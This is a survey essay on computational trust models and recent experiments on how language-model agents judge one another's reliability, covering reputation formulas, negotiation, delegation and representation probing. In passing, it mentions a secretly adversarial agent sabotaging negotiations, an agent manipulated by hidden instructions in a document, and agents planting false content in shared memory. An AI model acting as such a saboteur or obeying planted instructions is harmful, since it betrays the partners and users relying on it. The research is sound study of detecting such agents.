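| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
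| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 92.5% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

The three larger models did this without special training. The two small ones did much worse on GPQA, probably because they could not tell which of the earlier science answers were right. An agent that judges others by their past answers needs some competence of its own, but this requirement is not visible in a count of successes and failures.

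Every model in the table answered more questions correctly when it used the record. The last column shows how relying on the record lowered accuracy when the peer with the perfect record began to give wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 98.9% to 65.6%. GPT-5-mini lost less than seven points, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it also checked the answers itself.

The gains were smaller and less consistent in an easier version where the peers were four different language models that all tried to answer correctly. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.5% without the record and 85.0% with it. The strongest peer in that version was also Gemini 3 Flash, so the model had little to learn from that peer. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 points.

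Real records are rarely as clear as five right answers against five wrong ones. B and C have equal records, but the first stage would require A to name one of them. A could not answer that both are good enough, or that neither is.

### Negotiating with a hidden adversary

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies trust among agents that react to the model judging them, unlike the peers in the experiments above. Five agents negotiate a project such as a drone delivery service. They have to settle five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four of the five votes. Each agent has a private score for every option and a private minimum score for an acceptable deal. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail and has to hide this behind plausible objections.

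The same five agents play 20 games, each over a different project. Between games, the negotiating agents keep nothing except a trust value for each of the others. The researchers compared three ways of producing these values:

- *Beta*: the language model counts good and bad observations, and code calculates the trust value.
- *Rubric*: the model rates each agent on five set measures, such as how often its vote sank a deal that would otherwise have passed.
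- *Free-form*: the model chooses its own criteria.

For the first method, Sarker and colleagues adapted the beta reputation system. An agent might receive a good observation for accepting an offer that met its stated conditions, or a bad one for demanding an option, being offered it and then demanding something else. Rejecting a deal does not count against an agent, since honest agents do that too. The code scales the counts so that each game adds at most one unit of evidence, then applies a forgetting factor of 0.9.

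If an agent received eight good and two bad observations in the first game, these would count as 0.8 and 0.2, and trust in it would be 1.8/3 = 0.6. If every later game produced the same observations, trust would approach 9/12 = 0.75, the value that the original formula gives for 8 successes in 10.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because other models either reached agreement in more than 94% of games without any trust values, which left little to improve, or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main setting, the beta method gave the adversary the lowest trust value in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Free-form judgement did so in about 98% of assessments for Gemini, but in 75% to 89% for Grok. With the rubric, Grok did better than Gemini. Only the beta method stayed above 89% for both models.

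It identified the adversary mainly by raising trust in everyone else. Trust in honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80, while trust in the adversary stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, near the value for a stranger. An agent that compared the others' trust values would find the adversary, but one that only checked whether each value was above 0.4 would not.

Trust values alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement under any of the methods, even when agents knew the adversary. The researchers then added instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. To find out whether these instructions changed the trust values or only their use, they also gave instructed agents the values that uninstructed agents had formed. The next table shows the share of games in which Grok reached agreement in a setting with one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest agents. Without trust values,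 the share was 45.5%.

| Method | Trust values only | The same values, with instructions | Values formed and used with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from using the same trust values differently. Sarker and colleagues call the lost agreements the *trust–agreement gap*, the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its trust values and the rate it does reach. They give a lower bound for the gap because nobody can test every possible instruction. For the beta method, it is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points, or 47% of the games that had ended without a deal. The instructions alone were not enough, since instructed Grok agents reached agreement in 49.0% of games when every trust value was fixed at 0.5.

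A deal survives one rejection, so the adversary could not block it alone. It often succeeded because an honest hard bargainer also rejected the deal, holding out for better terms. According to the agents' private reasoning, the bargainer noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents wrote that the adversary would reject the deal anyway and that their own vote therefore made no difference.

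The size of the gap varied. With two hard bargainers, Grok's lower bounds were between 3.5 and 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Instructions made no significant difference for Gemini under any method. Gemini disregarded its trust values in at least 74% of the cases where an honest agent's rejection caused a deal to fail.

Jøsang's distinction between reliability trust and decision trust describes this result well, because the agents had good estimates but no rule for acting on them. The thresholds in models from the 1990s were crude, but they at least specified when an agent should rely on another. A language model that receives a trust value of 0.42 has to come up with its own rule for whether that is high enough.

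### Checking too much

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested the same step in newer models. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The rules state every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each point. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, so turning evidence into a good decision is difficult for many current models but possible for at least one.

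The weaker models usually adjusted in the right direction after seeing evidence, but they bought more protection than they needed. In one scenario, the best choice was the basic contract after a partner succeeded and a contract that rewarded performance after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

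The models also ran tests they did not need. In the 32 scenarios where skipping the test was the best choice, Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini in 26. One of these tests cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by 0.046. Following Castelfranchi and Falcone's advice to stop looking for evidence when the search takes more resources than the evidence is worth would have prevented this. Giving the models the exact probabilities corrected some mistakes and caused others, so here, too, a better estimate did not guarantee a better decision.

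Checking can also serve as a measure of trust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had models play a game in which four agents must find a password to escape. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin. A wrong password kills the agent that enters it, and if nobody tries one, a random agent dies. Chen compared how often the same model checked its teammates when it remembered earlier games and when it did not.

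With one reliably correct scripted agent among its teammates, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its checks from 4.9 to 1.3 per game and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. This drop in checks is close to Taddeo's idea of e-trust as saved effort. Taddeo's equation did not specify the total against which to measure an agent's resources, and Chen solves this problem by measuring each model against itself.

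The language models did not respond to failures as the beta formula predicts. If trust depends only on the number of failures, two in a row should have the same effect as two far apart. If older failures are forgotten, a recent one should matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent after that agent failed twice in a row, but 24% when the two failures were far apart, even though one of them was more recent. Chen suggests that two consecutive failures fit together into a story that the agent is unreliable. This explanation is tentative because there were only ten runs for each pattern of failures.

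### Looking for trust inside a model

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-J-6B, an older open model, because all of its internal values are accessible.

For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show its opposite. In the stories about willingness, Alice is either willing or unwilling to help her colleague Katherine. GPT-J then processed the stories, producing a list of 4,096 numbers at each of its 28 layers for every word or part of a word. The researchers calculated the difference between the average list for the positive stories and the average list for the negative ones. They averaged this difference over all layers to get a direction in the model's internal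 space that represents the concept.

*Cosine similarity* compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers listed the concepts that each of five theories associates with trust and measured how similar each one was to Katherine's trust in Alice. They counted a similarity above 0.6 as significant, because only 20% of pairs in a separate set of emotions and attitudes exceeded it.

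| Theory | Average similarity | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.730 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.697 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister (trust between colleagues) | 0.670 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight (trust in new working relationships) | 0.664 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer (ability, benevolence and integrity) | 0.453 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, which has both the highest average and the most concepts above 0.6. Counting concepts favours theories with more of them, however, and McKnight's theory has the largest share above 0.6, at 83%.

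The ranking by average depends heavily on two concepts: benevolence, which has a similarity of −0.14, and taking risks for someone, which has −0.85. Without benevolence, McKnight's average would be 0.83, the highest of all. Without both, Mayer's would be 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi and Falcone's. The figure for benevolence is puzzling. Its positive stories, in which Alice kindly helps Katherine and expects nothing in return, are very like those for willingness to help, which has a similarity of 0.89. The difference may come from the negative stories, which describe spite for benevolence and reluctance for willingness.

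The threshold is also easier to pass than it looks. Around half of the pairs used to set it combine something pleasant with something unpleasant, such as happiness and anger, which lowers the threshold. Most of the concepts on the five lists are good qualities, so they could resemble trust simply because the stories about them are pleasant.

Even with better stories, cosine similarity could only show that GPT-J represents two concepts similarly. It compares individual words, but the theories differ in how they connect those words. The list for Marsh's theory leaves out utility, importance and risk, which his formulas need, and no list of similarities could show whether a model multiplies or divides anything. The measure also doesn't show that GPT-J uses this direction when it makes decisions. Researchers could test that by adding the direction to the model's internal values and checking whether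 it then delegates more. Debnath and colleagues suggest steering models this way but have not yet tried it.

### Whether the agents hold an attitude

Trust scores that code calculates are not evidence that the agents have an attitude of trust, because the scores are part of the surrounding system and the agents may not know they exist.

The study of GPT-J and the pilot with the professor and his student both concern people's trust in each other. They show, at most, that a model has a concept of trust. A model can have that concept without trusting anyone, just as a person can understand jealousy without being jealous.

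Epistemic Context Learning and Chen's game provide better evidence, because in them the models themselves rely on other agents. A model acts on what it has learned about a particular peer, even to its own disadvantage when a trusted peer starts being wrong. If anything that plays the role of a belief counts as one, these models have beliefs about their peers' reliability. Chen makes no claim about what the models believe internally.

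The negotiating agents are a more doubtful case of trust. Their trust in each other at the start of a game was a number in the prompt, which the researchers could replace with a fixed or random one. An agent couldn't check the number because it had no memory of earlier games. It also didn't know whether a low value meant that another agent was incompetent, stubborn or dishonest. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that the agents lacked the beliefs that make up trust. When the agents chose their own criteria, they gave 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, but they shifted about 30% of the weight to other criteria from one game to the next, and people seldom revise their standards that much after every meeting.

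None of these studies tests the most distinctive feature of trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, that the trustor treats an unwilling trustee differently from an incapable one. Agents in the negotiations faced a capable but unwilling adversary, and agents in the easier version of Epistemic Context Learning faced weak peers who were willing but often incapable. No agent had to deal with both. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the distinction between competence and willingness to help keep people from relying on language agents more than is warranted. It recommends measuring success by appropriate delegation, verification and intervention, and not only by user approval.

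The delegation example could test whether a language-model agent distinguishes ability from willingness on its own. The agent would read the records of B and C, including the reasons for each failure, but its prompt would contain no theory of trust. If it asked B first, offered B better terms after a refusal and supervised C more closely, it would be acting on separate beliefs about what each can do and what each will do. If it treated them alike, a single number would describe its trust just as well.

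## What the models share and where they divide

The first table compares the models on the four opening questions.

| Model | What trust is | Parts | Trustor's goals | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | A value that works "as if" the agent trusted | Competence, in the threshold only | Multiply the trust value | Experience, plus the designer's risk and utility values |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | A mental state | Opportunity, ability, willingness | A condition of trust, and part of the later decision | The trustor's certainty of each belief |
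| Herzig and colleagues | A goal and three beliefs | Capability, power, willingness | A condition of trust | No numbers |
| PRTL* | A belief about probabilities | Competence, disposition | Absent | The designer's model, updated by observation |
| Singh | Dependence between components | None | Absent | No numbers |
| Beta system, subjective logic | An estimate from evidence | None in the basic version | Part of the later decision | Counts, plus the designer's prior and forgetting factor |
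| ReGreT, FIRE | A weighted average of ratings | Sources of evidence | In ReGreT, hidden in the weights | Ratings, plus the designer's weights |
| Taddeo | A property of a relation | None | A condition of trust | Counts, plus the designer's exponent |
| Jlassi and colleagues | A record of correct claims | Domains | Absent, but the stakes select the statistic | Counts |
| Epistemic Context Learning | Choosing which peer to believe | None | Absent | Training |

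The second table gives the results of the delegation example, in which B refused two of its ten jobs and C botched two.

| Model | B, routine | C, routine | B, urgent | C, urgent | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Delegates only the urgent job, to B |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Asks B first if refusals come early |
| Hübner and colleagues | No trust | 0.8 | No trust | 0.8 | Chooses C |
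| Herzig and colleagues | Lack of trust | Distrust | Lack of trust | Distrust | Delegates to neither |
| PRTL*, disposition trust | 0 or 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 or 0.8 | 0.8 | Depends on how the designer models refusals |
| Beta system | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Has no preference |
| FIRE, own experience | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has no preference |
| Taddeo, success ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Picks either |
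| Jlassi and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.49 | Prefers B |

Every model starts from the same record, but C's value for the routine job ranges from 0.15 to 0.8. Urgency raises trust only in Marsh's model and lowers it only in the model by Jlassi and colleagues.

Most of the models use evidence about the trustee to assign it a trust value for one kind of task, then apply a cut-off to that value to reach a decision. No model derives the cut-off from the trustee's record alone.

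### People, machines and the word "trust"

In 1996, Jøsang, as quoted by Viljanen, defined trust differently for two kinds of trustee. Trusting a "passionate" entity, such as a person, means believing that it will behave without malicious intent. Trusting a "rational" entity, such as a machine, means believing that it will resist malicious manipulation by a passionate entity. A cash machine, for example, has no intentions towards its users, but a thief may tamper with it.

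These definitions suit security but leave out honest failure. C has no malicious intent toward A and nobody has tampered with it, so A could trust C completely by either definition and still get two botched jobs out of ten. Language-model agents also blur the distinction between malice and manipulation. An agent that acts against its partners because of instructions hidden in a document has been manipulated, but its partners have to treat it as malicious.

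In *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, Gollmann (2006) objects to the word "trust", which he calls a "fashionable anthropomorphic term". In the computer security of the 1980s, a *trusted* component was one whose failure could break the system's security, and a *trustworthy* component came with evidence that this would not happen. Later, "trust management" meant decentralised access control, and "trusted code" meant code with many privileges.

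Terms like "trust" can mislead people about why a rule exists. A company that gives a partner access only to the files for a joint project may seem to distrust the partner, when it is just giving people what they need for their work. Gollmann accepts "trust" as a placeholder while researchers are still working out a problem, but wants them to replace it with more precise terms afterwards.

Those who see trust as an attitude can best reply that they have already supplied the precise terms. Herzig and colleagues state which goal and which three beliefs make up trust, so a reader can substitute these wherever the word occurs. Gollmann himself considers "trust" a natural word for a user's willingness to risk money or personal data on a website, because that is a matter of psychology. An agent with goals and beliefs about its partner's intentions resembles that user more than it resembles a file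 permission.

This reply answers the charge of vagueness. It doesn't stop the public from misunderstanding the word, since few people who hear that one program trusts another will think of Herzig's definition. It also doesn't justify the word "trust" in models whose variable is only a success rate, where "estimated reliability" would be clearer.

The attitude view also makes systems harder to design. Christianson (2013) considers trust essential in any distributed system because no user can directly inspect its remote parts. But building a system becomes "more akin to diplomacy than engineering" if its design requires agents to reason accurately about situations that contradict their own beliefs.

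### Qualities, sources and domains

The models divide trust in three ways. Castelfranchi and Falcone divide it by the trustee's qualities, which helps A understand why B might fail. ReGreT and FIRE divide it by the source of A's information, which shows how A knows about B. Jlassi and colleagues divide it by domain, which shows what B is good at.

Only models that divide trust into qualities are designed to separate B from C. Jlassi and colleagues also rank B above C, but only because an agent that declines to make a claim leaves nothing to check. Accounts of trust between people support dividing trust into qualities too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person is clearly competent and committed to doing what others trust them to do, but philosophers dispute whether the person also needs a particular motive.

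Melaye, Demazeau and Bouron point out in *Which Adequate Trust Model for Trust Networks?* that the components ReGreT calculates correspond to what Castelfranchi and Falcone treat as the sources of beliefs. The two ways of dividing trust can therefore be used one after the other. A could collect evidence from its own records and from witnesses, then use all of it to estimate B's ability and willingness.

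Combining the divisions leaves even less evidence for each value. With two qualities, two sources and five domains, A would have to estimate 20 values for B from only ten past jobs.

Dividing trust by qualities also requires a trustee that can be willing or unwilling, whereas dividing it by source works for anything. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives trust scores to stored notes. A note can earn up to 10 points:

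- 4 for votes by agents
- 2 for votes by people
- 2 for a working example
- 1 for caveats
- 1 for being recent

A note can be wrong or out of date, but it cannot refuse.

### Where goals enter

Castelfranchi and Falcone, Herzig and colleagues, and Taddeo all hold that trust requires a goal. Chandrasekharan (2002) objects that people also trust someone for an open set of tasks. A person may trust an old friend, for example, without having a particular task in mind. The dispositional trust of Herzig and colleagues partly covers such cases, since it requires only a goal that the trustor might have some day, but it still applies to a particular goal and action.

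Marsh multiplies trust by the utility and importance of the goal, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone, like Jøsang, consider the goal's value only later, when the agent decides what to do.

A model that seems to have no goals can also depend on them. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that ReGreT's weights partly encode what the agent wants. In their example, a buyer bases 80% of a seller's trust value on price and 20% on delivery time. If a seller scores 0.9 on price and 0.4 on delivery, this buyer's trust is 0.8, but a buyer in a hurry, who reverses the weights, trusts the same seller at 0.5. A third agent that received only one of these values would not know how much of it reflected the buyer's priorities.

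PRTL* and Jamshidi's compliance score leave out the trustor's goals altogether. For Jamshidi's score this makes sense, because it serves whoever runs the system.

### Where the numbers come from

The designer sets some values in every numerical model. A stranger's starting value is 0 in Jamshidi's system and 0.5 in the basic beta system. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory that has to detect agents planting false content, starts each agent with the equivalent of one extra success, which raises the starting value to 0.667. With that start, 8 successes in 10 would give B a value of 10/13 = 0.77, instead of the basic system's 0.75.

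The designer's choices can matter even when the record is long. *SuperLocalMemory* reports a test in which an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began inserting contradictory content. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If all 200 operations had counted equally, the score would have ended near 0.5, so the system must give extra weight to bad operations or to recent ones.

The memory for coding agents uses the opposite weighting. A new note with a working example and caveats scores 7 out of 10 before anyone has voted on it. Three votes in favour from agents and one from a person raise the score only to 7.71, so it is hard to inflate with a few votes. But the score also cannot fall below 4 while the note is new, even if every vote is against it.

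In other models, the agent judges the values itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone's trustor has to decide how certain it is of each belief, and some of the negotiating language models chose their own criteria. This lets an agent account for circumstances the designer did not foresee, but two agents with the same evidence may reach different values.

Counting still requires someone to decide what to count, even though it seems more objective. In the system of Jlassi and colleagues, an agent's trust value changes only after an outside judge rules on one of its claims, so the value can be no better than those rulings.

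Epistemic Context Learning replaces the formula with training. The designer chooses the training examples and rewards, and the model learns how to interpret a peer's record. This leaves no weight or forgetting factor for a person to inspect and correct.

Tagliaferri and Aldini complain in *A Trust Logic for the Varieties of Trust* that the few computer scientists who study trust itself mostly derive new trust values from existing ones and seldom explain how to get the initial ones. This is a fair criticism of PRTL*, which needs probabilities for the trustee's goals and intentions before it can calculate anything. It applies less to the beta system, which specifies a starting value for strangers, though that value is a convention and isn't based on evidence about them.

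### Whether one answer predicts the others

If the choice between treating trust as an attitude and using the word as a metaphor were fundamental, a model's other assumptions should be predictable from it. A model that treats trust as an attitude should divide trust by the trustee's qualities, require a goal and base its numbers on the agent's own judgment. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model does all three. A model that uses the word as a metaphor should have a single trust value, involve no goals and take its numbers from data, and Jamshidi's score largely fits this description.

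Several models fit neither:

- Marsh claims only "as if" trust, and for him the resemblance to human behaviour is "a nice bonus", as he writes in the eCampusOntario textbook. Yet goals have more influence on his trust value than on anyone else's.
- Taddeo denies that artificial agents have mental states but makes a goal a condition of trust.
- PRTL* represents mental states but does not require the trustor to want anything from the trustee.
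- Hübner and colleagues built an agent with explicit goals and beliefs that gets its numbers by counting answered requests.
- Akintunde and colleagues separate ability from intention without modelling the trustor's beliefs.

All the models here that treat trust as an attitude distinguish what the trustee can do from what it will do. The model of Akintunde and colleagues also makes this distinction, but it does not treat trust as an attitude.

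There is also some evidence that a model's reading of trust affects how complete the model is. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir assessed 18 models and found that three represent trust fully in terms of beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. Two of these, Castelfranchi and Falcone's and that of Herzig and colleagues, do not explain how the agent forms its beliefs, while the 15 models outside this group all explain their calculations at least in part. The third attitude model, BDI+Repage, explains both the attitudes and how the beliefs are formed, so the gap is not inevitable and may simply reflect what researchers in each tradition worked on first.

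Melaye and colleagues answer the related objection that Castelfranchi and Falcone's model imitates people and therefore does not suit rational agents. They accept the objection for a purely artificial system, but argue that if people also take part, agents need a model that allows for irrational partners.

### How surveys classify the models

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir compare three earlier classifications and add their own. The next table shows where three of the models belong in each.

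| Classification | Main distinction | Marsh | Castelfranchi and Falcone | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabater and Sierra | Whether trust consists of beliefs | Numerical | Cognitive | Numerical |
| Balke and colleagues | Whether the agent uses others' reports | Trust | Trust | Reputation |
| eRep, a European project | Who evaluates, and from what evidence | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent with others' reports |
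| Pinyol and Sabater-Mir | Whether the model says how to decide | Trust | Trust | Partly trust |

The first classification separates Marsh's model from Castelfranchi and Falcone's, while the other three group the two together. Marsh disagrees with Castelfranchi and Falcone about what trust is, but in both models an agent judges partners by itself and then decides.

The surveys also disagree about what counts as a trust model. By Balke's criterion, A has a trust value for B while it uses only its own record, and a reputation value once it includes a witness's report. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir find this "very questionable". They hold that trust implies a decision, so a model that only produces scores is not a trust model. They ask, for example, whether an agent should prefer a partner with a trust of 0.6 and a reliability of 1 or one with a trust of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. FIRE and ReGreT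 produce such pairs but have no rule for choosing between them. By their criterion, the beta formula is not a trust model either, although it produces exactly what Jøsang calls reliability trust.

In *A Logical Language for Computational Trust*, Tagliaferri (2019) discusses the models of Marsh and of Castelfranchi and Falcone as classical examples of computational trust, but puts the beta approach in a separate section on variations. Viljanen includes PolicyMaker and KeyNote among thirteen trust models but leaves out Castelfranchi and Falcone's. In Gollmann's view, PolicyMaker and KeyNote manage access control, not trust.

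Viljanen lists the kinds of information that each model uses, such as the trustee's identity, its history and the value of the action. A model can appear under several headings. The only information that all thirteen models use is some way to recognise the trustee.

Tagliaferri and Aldini classify ideas of trust along three dimensions, which give eight types:

- *Strategic* trust depends on knowledge about the trustee, while *moralistic* trust comes from the trustor's upbringing and values.
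- *Particular* trust concerns known individuals, while *general* trust extends to strangers or whole groups.
- *Simplex* trust concerns one kind of task, while *multiplex* trust covers many tasks or none in particular.

Nearly all the models here describe strategic, particular, simplex trust. Marsh's basic trust is an exception, because it concerns nobody in particular and applies to any task. A purely moralistic agent would trust B and C without looking at their records, so it could not use the information in the delegation example.

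### What a competition can compare

Most experiments that compare trust models come from researchers who designed one of them, and the set-up often favours that model, as it did with FIRE and the contract nets. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed, the art appraisal simulation in which Hübner and colleagues later tested their agent, was an attempt at a neutral comparison. Teams entered their agents in competitions under common rules.

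Agents appraise paintings from ten eras for clients who pay $100 per appraisal. An agent can buy another agent's opinion of a painting for $10, or its assessment of a third agent for $1, but the seller may lie. The agent with the most money at the end wins.

In *The ART of IAM*, Teacy, Huynh and colleagues describe IAM, the agent with which they won the 2006 competition. There were 17 entries, and the best five played a final of ten games with 60 rounds each. IAM estimated how widely each appraiser's errors varied and gave more weight to the more accurate appraisers. It also tested whether the errors were too large to come from an honest appraiser. It earned 28% more than the runner-up.

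| Agent | Average profit | Share of costs spent on others' opinions | Profit if agents had paid for every recorded opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | $131,583 | 59% | $131,253 |
| Neil | $103,023 | 7% | $126,113 |
| Frost | $102,577 | 32% | $78,452 |
| Sabatini | $101,411 | 39% | $81,344 |
| Joey | $92,479 | 0% | $113,911 |

The last column is included because the records contained more opinions than payments. If agents had paid for every opinion, IAM's lead would have been only 4%, and Joey would have come third instead of last. Teacy and colleagues do not call the official scores wrong, since some agents may have received opinions they had not asked for.

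The finalists spent almost nothing on reputation. With only five agents in a game, each could soon judge the others from its own experience. The rules also required a reputation value to be a number between 0 and 1 but didn't define what it meant. Teacy and colleagues give the example of two agents that both use low numbers for reliable partners, but one reports variances and the other standard deviations. A variance of 10 is a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the same number from the two agents means different things. Agents that exchanged the values in the delegation example would have the same problem.

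The Southampton team won again the next year, according to the University of Southampton's *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (2007). But success depended on the opponents. In *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, Carbo and Molina (2015) ran repeated games among the competitors from 2006 to 2008. After each game, they replaced the agent that earned least with a copy of the winner.

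When the simulation started with the 16 agents from the 2007 competition, the winner, IAM2, spread to six copies but never formed a majority. The population settled at 10 or 11 copies of artgente, which had come sixth in the competition, and the rest were IAM2. For 2008, the competition's runner-up, connected, ended with seven or eight of the 11 places, and the winner, uno2008, had the others. Carbo and Molina conclude that both winners did well among varied opponents but badly against copies of themselves. They regard their method as an addition to the competition, not a fairer replacement.

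A shared score such as profit can be used to compare models that measure different things, because it measures the results of agents' decisions. Marsh's value of 0.49 and the beta estimate of 0.75 are not on the same scale, but a competition could still show which agent chooses better partners.

Researchers cannot tell from the score which value is more accurate. They could check the beta estimate directly, since about three quarters of the jobs given to agents with an estimate of 0.75 should succeed. They cannot check Marsh's value this way because it does not predict a success rate.

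Profit also depends on more than trust. IAM saved money by spending only $4 on each of its own appraisals, after its designers worked out that spending more added little accuracy. To compare only the trust models, researchers would have to put each one into the same agent and change nothing else. Sarker and colleagues did something similar when they gave negotiating agents the same trust values with and without instructions for using them.

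### The trustee's part

Chandrasekharan argues that the models of Marsh and of Castelfranchi and Falcone focus too much on the trustor. In them, the trustor calculates and decides while the trustee just waits for the result. Real trustees send signals and answer questions, and honest ones try to win trust.

Chandrasekharan also thinks the models neglect the surroundings. Suppose a passenger who has often travelled safely in a particular taxi sees its driver come out of a bar. The driver seems sober and may only have gone in to look for a friend, but the passenger will probably not get in. Marsh's formula could represent this as higher risk or lower competence, but it gives an agent no way to recognise that the bar matters.

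The alternative is to let trustees signal their own quality. In the biologist Amotz Zahavi's theory of animal signals, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sickly male lacks the resources to grow one. A peahen can compare tails without observing each male for a long time. Chandrasekharan proposes giving artificial agents similar signals, supported by a programming language that would work as an institution.

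Software agents could use deposits for this purpose. Suppose a candidate earns a fee for completing a job but loses a deposit of three times the fee if it refuses or fails. If the work costs it nothing, the candidate makes money on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. B and C could both afford this deposit, but an agent that succeeds 60% of the time could not. A deposit lost only by refusing would separate B from C. C never refuses, so it could offer any amount, while B would lose money on average if the deposit were more than four times the fee.

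The criticism is right about the two models it addresses but applies less to some others. In FIRE, a trustee can present references from earlier customers. Singh's logic includes the trustee's commitments, and Centeio Jorge suggests that machines ask their teammates about competence and willingness.

These contributions take fewer resources to produce than a peacock's tail, so a trustor still has to judge how far to believe them. Deposits would reduce this problem, but both agents would have to trust a third party to hold the money and decide whether the job has failed.
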